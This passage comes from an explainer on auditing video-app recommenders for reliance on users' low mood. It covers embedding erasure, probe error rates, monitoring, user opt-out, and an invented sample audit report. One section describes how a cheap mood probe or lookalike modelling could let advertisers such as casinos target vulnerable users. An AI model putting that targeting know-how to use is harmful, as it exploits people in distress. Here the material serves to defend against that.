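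RAID usually kept the attacker from doing better than guessing. The exception was the recommender LightGCN on the largest music dataset, where the attacker's balanced accuracy fell only from 0.73 to 0.64 for gender (guessing gives 0.50) and from 0.58 to 0.48 for age group (guessing gives 0.33). The recommender lost no accuracy, and the right item was still in the top ten for 11.2 per cent of users. In separate runs with the same recommender and data, the attacker did no better than guessing, but the share of users with the right item in the top ten fell to about 8 per cent. Complete protection may therefore reduce recommendation accuracy by much more than the average of 6 per cent suggests.

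Low mood would be harder than gender to remove with RAID. The method requires each user's group label during training, and the researchers dropped users whose group they didn't know. A company would have to ask every user about their mood or infer it, and such inference is what the defence is meant to prevent. RAID also handles only categories, so scores on a mood scale would have to be grouped into levels. The attacker saw only the embeddings, but recommendation lists can also reveal private facts.

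Removing mood information by any method also prevents the feed from offering calmer content when a user's mood is low, and the feed may still show everyone content that is dangerous mainly to people in distress.

### Keeping the signal for protection

When someone is in danger late at night, the platform's data may be the only evidence of it. If the embeddings encode the crisis, erasing that information could remove the only chance to offer help in time.

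But if one user in 1,000 is in crisis and the probe has the error rates from the earlier example, a platform that alerted the police about every flagged user would be wrong about 285 times for every time it was right. Such a probe is suitable only for responses that do no harm when they reach the wrong person, such as a small helpline link or a pause in notifications until morning.

Responses like these may not need a detector, because the app could give them to everyone after midnight. To justify a detector, the company should show in a trial that targeting the responses helps more people than giving them to everyone.

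The more serious objection is that a signal collected to protect users can later be used to sell to them, and new management could break a promise to keep the two uses separate. The company can reduce this risk by running the detector outside the ranker, letting it choose only between a few offers of help, and deleting each score immediately. It should also ask for explicit consent. It could not claim that the Digital Fairness Act required it to build the detector, because the proposed rules on advertising and pricing state that traders don't have to process extra data to find out who is vulnerable.

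### Monitoring, and leaving it to the user

A company that finds no harm, or has fixed the problem, still has to keep testing. Recommenders change constantly, so a ranking that does not rely on low mood in June may do so by September. The company can rerun the intervention on each major version and compare the change in exposure with a limit it set beforehand. Weekly tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce two or three false alarms a year. Repeating each positive test on a fresh set of evenings would cut that to about one every eight years.

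The objection to monitoring is that it protects nobody unless the company has committed to act on the results. It also needs new mood reports indefinitely, because each retrained model needs a new probe, and it keeps a mood detector permanently in use.

Another response is to let users switch off personalisation. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. According to the EDPB, platforms shouldn't nudge people towards the profiled feed, or keep collecting data to profile them while the non-profiled one is active. Letting users opt out respects their choices and requires no inference about their mood. But Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises EU policy on online manipulation for leaving too much responsibility with users. That criticism fits this case well, because someone in the middle of a binge is unlikely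 to look for a setting.

For an app shown to cause harm, the most defensible course is probably to erase the state when the ranker runs, retest every version, and offer overnight help to everyone. None of this requires the company to keep a mood score for any user.

### The probe as a hazard

A working crisis probe can be used to detect users in crisis, and it is short enough to copy into an email. If each embedding has 128 numbers, scoring 100 million users takes about 13 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

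A probe that is too inaccurate to help people can still be accurate enough to exploit them. In the earlier example of 100,000 users, more than nine in ten flags were wrong. Yet a casino that advertised to every flagged user would reach 70 per cent of the vulnerable users by paying for 21 per cent of the audience, and the wasted adverts would cost it little.

The labels are also dangerous. Kozaczuk and colleagues describe *lookalike modelling*, the standard way to find an audience, in which a company supplies example users and the system finds others with similar embeddings. A list of volunteers who had reported a crisis would work as the examples. Kozaczuk and colleagues' own search needs only a plain-language description and the stored embeddings, with no example users. An auditor or a marketer could use it to look for compulsive late-night viewers.

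An attacker doesn't need many labels either. In one test by Feng and colleagues, an attacker who knew the gender of a fifth of 6,040 film viewers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71. Knowing the gender of four fifths raised the accuracy only to 0.76.

Volunteers who agree to have a probe trained on their answers can't consent for the other users it could score, so the auditor should score only the volunteers. If a regulator needs an estimate for the whole platform, the secure server can compute the total and discard the individual scores.

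When the company retrains the model, the probe's weights lose most of their value, but the labels stay useful because anyone who has them and the new embeddings can fit a new probe in seconds. The auditor should therefore delete the link between labels and accounts as early as possible. Even if the auditor replaces names with codes, data protection law still applies while the company can match the codes to people. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, but that member states want to keep its definition of personal data.

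The eraser needs the same protection as the probe, because anyone who obtains it can recover the detector from it. Advertising and growth teams should have access to neither. The server should log every run, and a second person should approve any run on new users.

An auditor can publish the label definitions, the controls, the scores with their intervals and the effect on exposure. The weights, the state direction and the volunteers' vectors should stay private. A detailed list of the behaviours that best indicate a crisis should also stay private, because a company with its own logs could use it to build a detector. Withholding this material makes the work harder to check, so a second team should repeat the analysis on the secure server before publication.

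### A model report

A report should make clear which claim the auditor tested. The example report below, on the invented video app, would support a headline saying that the app shows people more sad videos when they are low, partly because of information associated with their mood, but not one saying that the app preys on them.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | The ranking in version 41 relies on information associated with low mood. |
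| People | 2,000 adult volunteers. The test used 4,000 evenings from 400 of them, about 800 of them low. The results may not apply to teenagers or to people who rarely open the app. |
| Label | One question on opening the app. "Low" means the lowest fifth of a person's own answers. |
| Encoding | Within-person AUROC of 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.73), against 0.66 for an untrained encoder and 0.64 for simple counts. |
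| Controls | Shuffled labels, evenings with similar viewing, random directions, and a comedy direction that should change the ranking and did. |
| Effect on the ranking | With candidates fixed, erasing low mood from the session embedding cut exposure to sad videos by 0.9 points (0.5 to 1.3). Of the random directions, 95% changed it by 0.4 points or less. Erasing low mood at every layer and retrieval route cut it by 2.0 points. |
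| Other explanations | Poor sleep, or something else that accompanies low mood, could account for the effect. |
| Not tested | Whether anyone was worse off, and whether the ranking relies on compulsive use or acute crisis. |
| Data handling | Labels and weights stay on a secure server until deletion on 1 March. A second team repeated the analysis there. |
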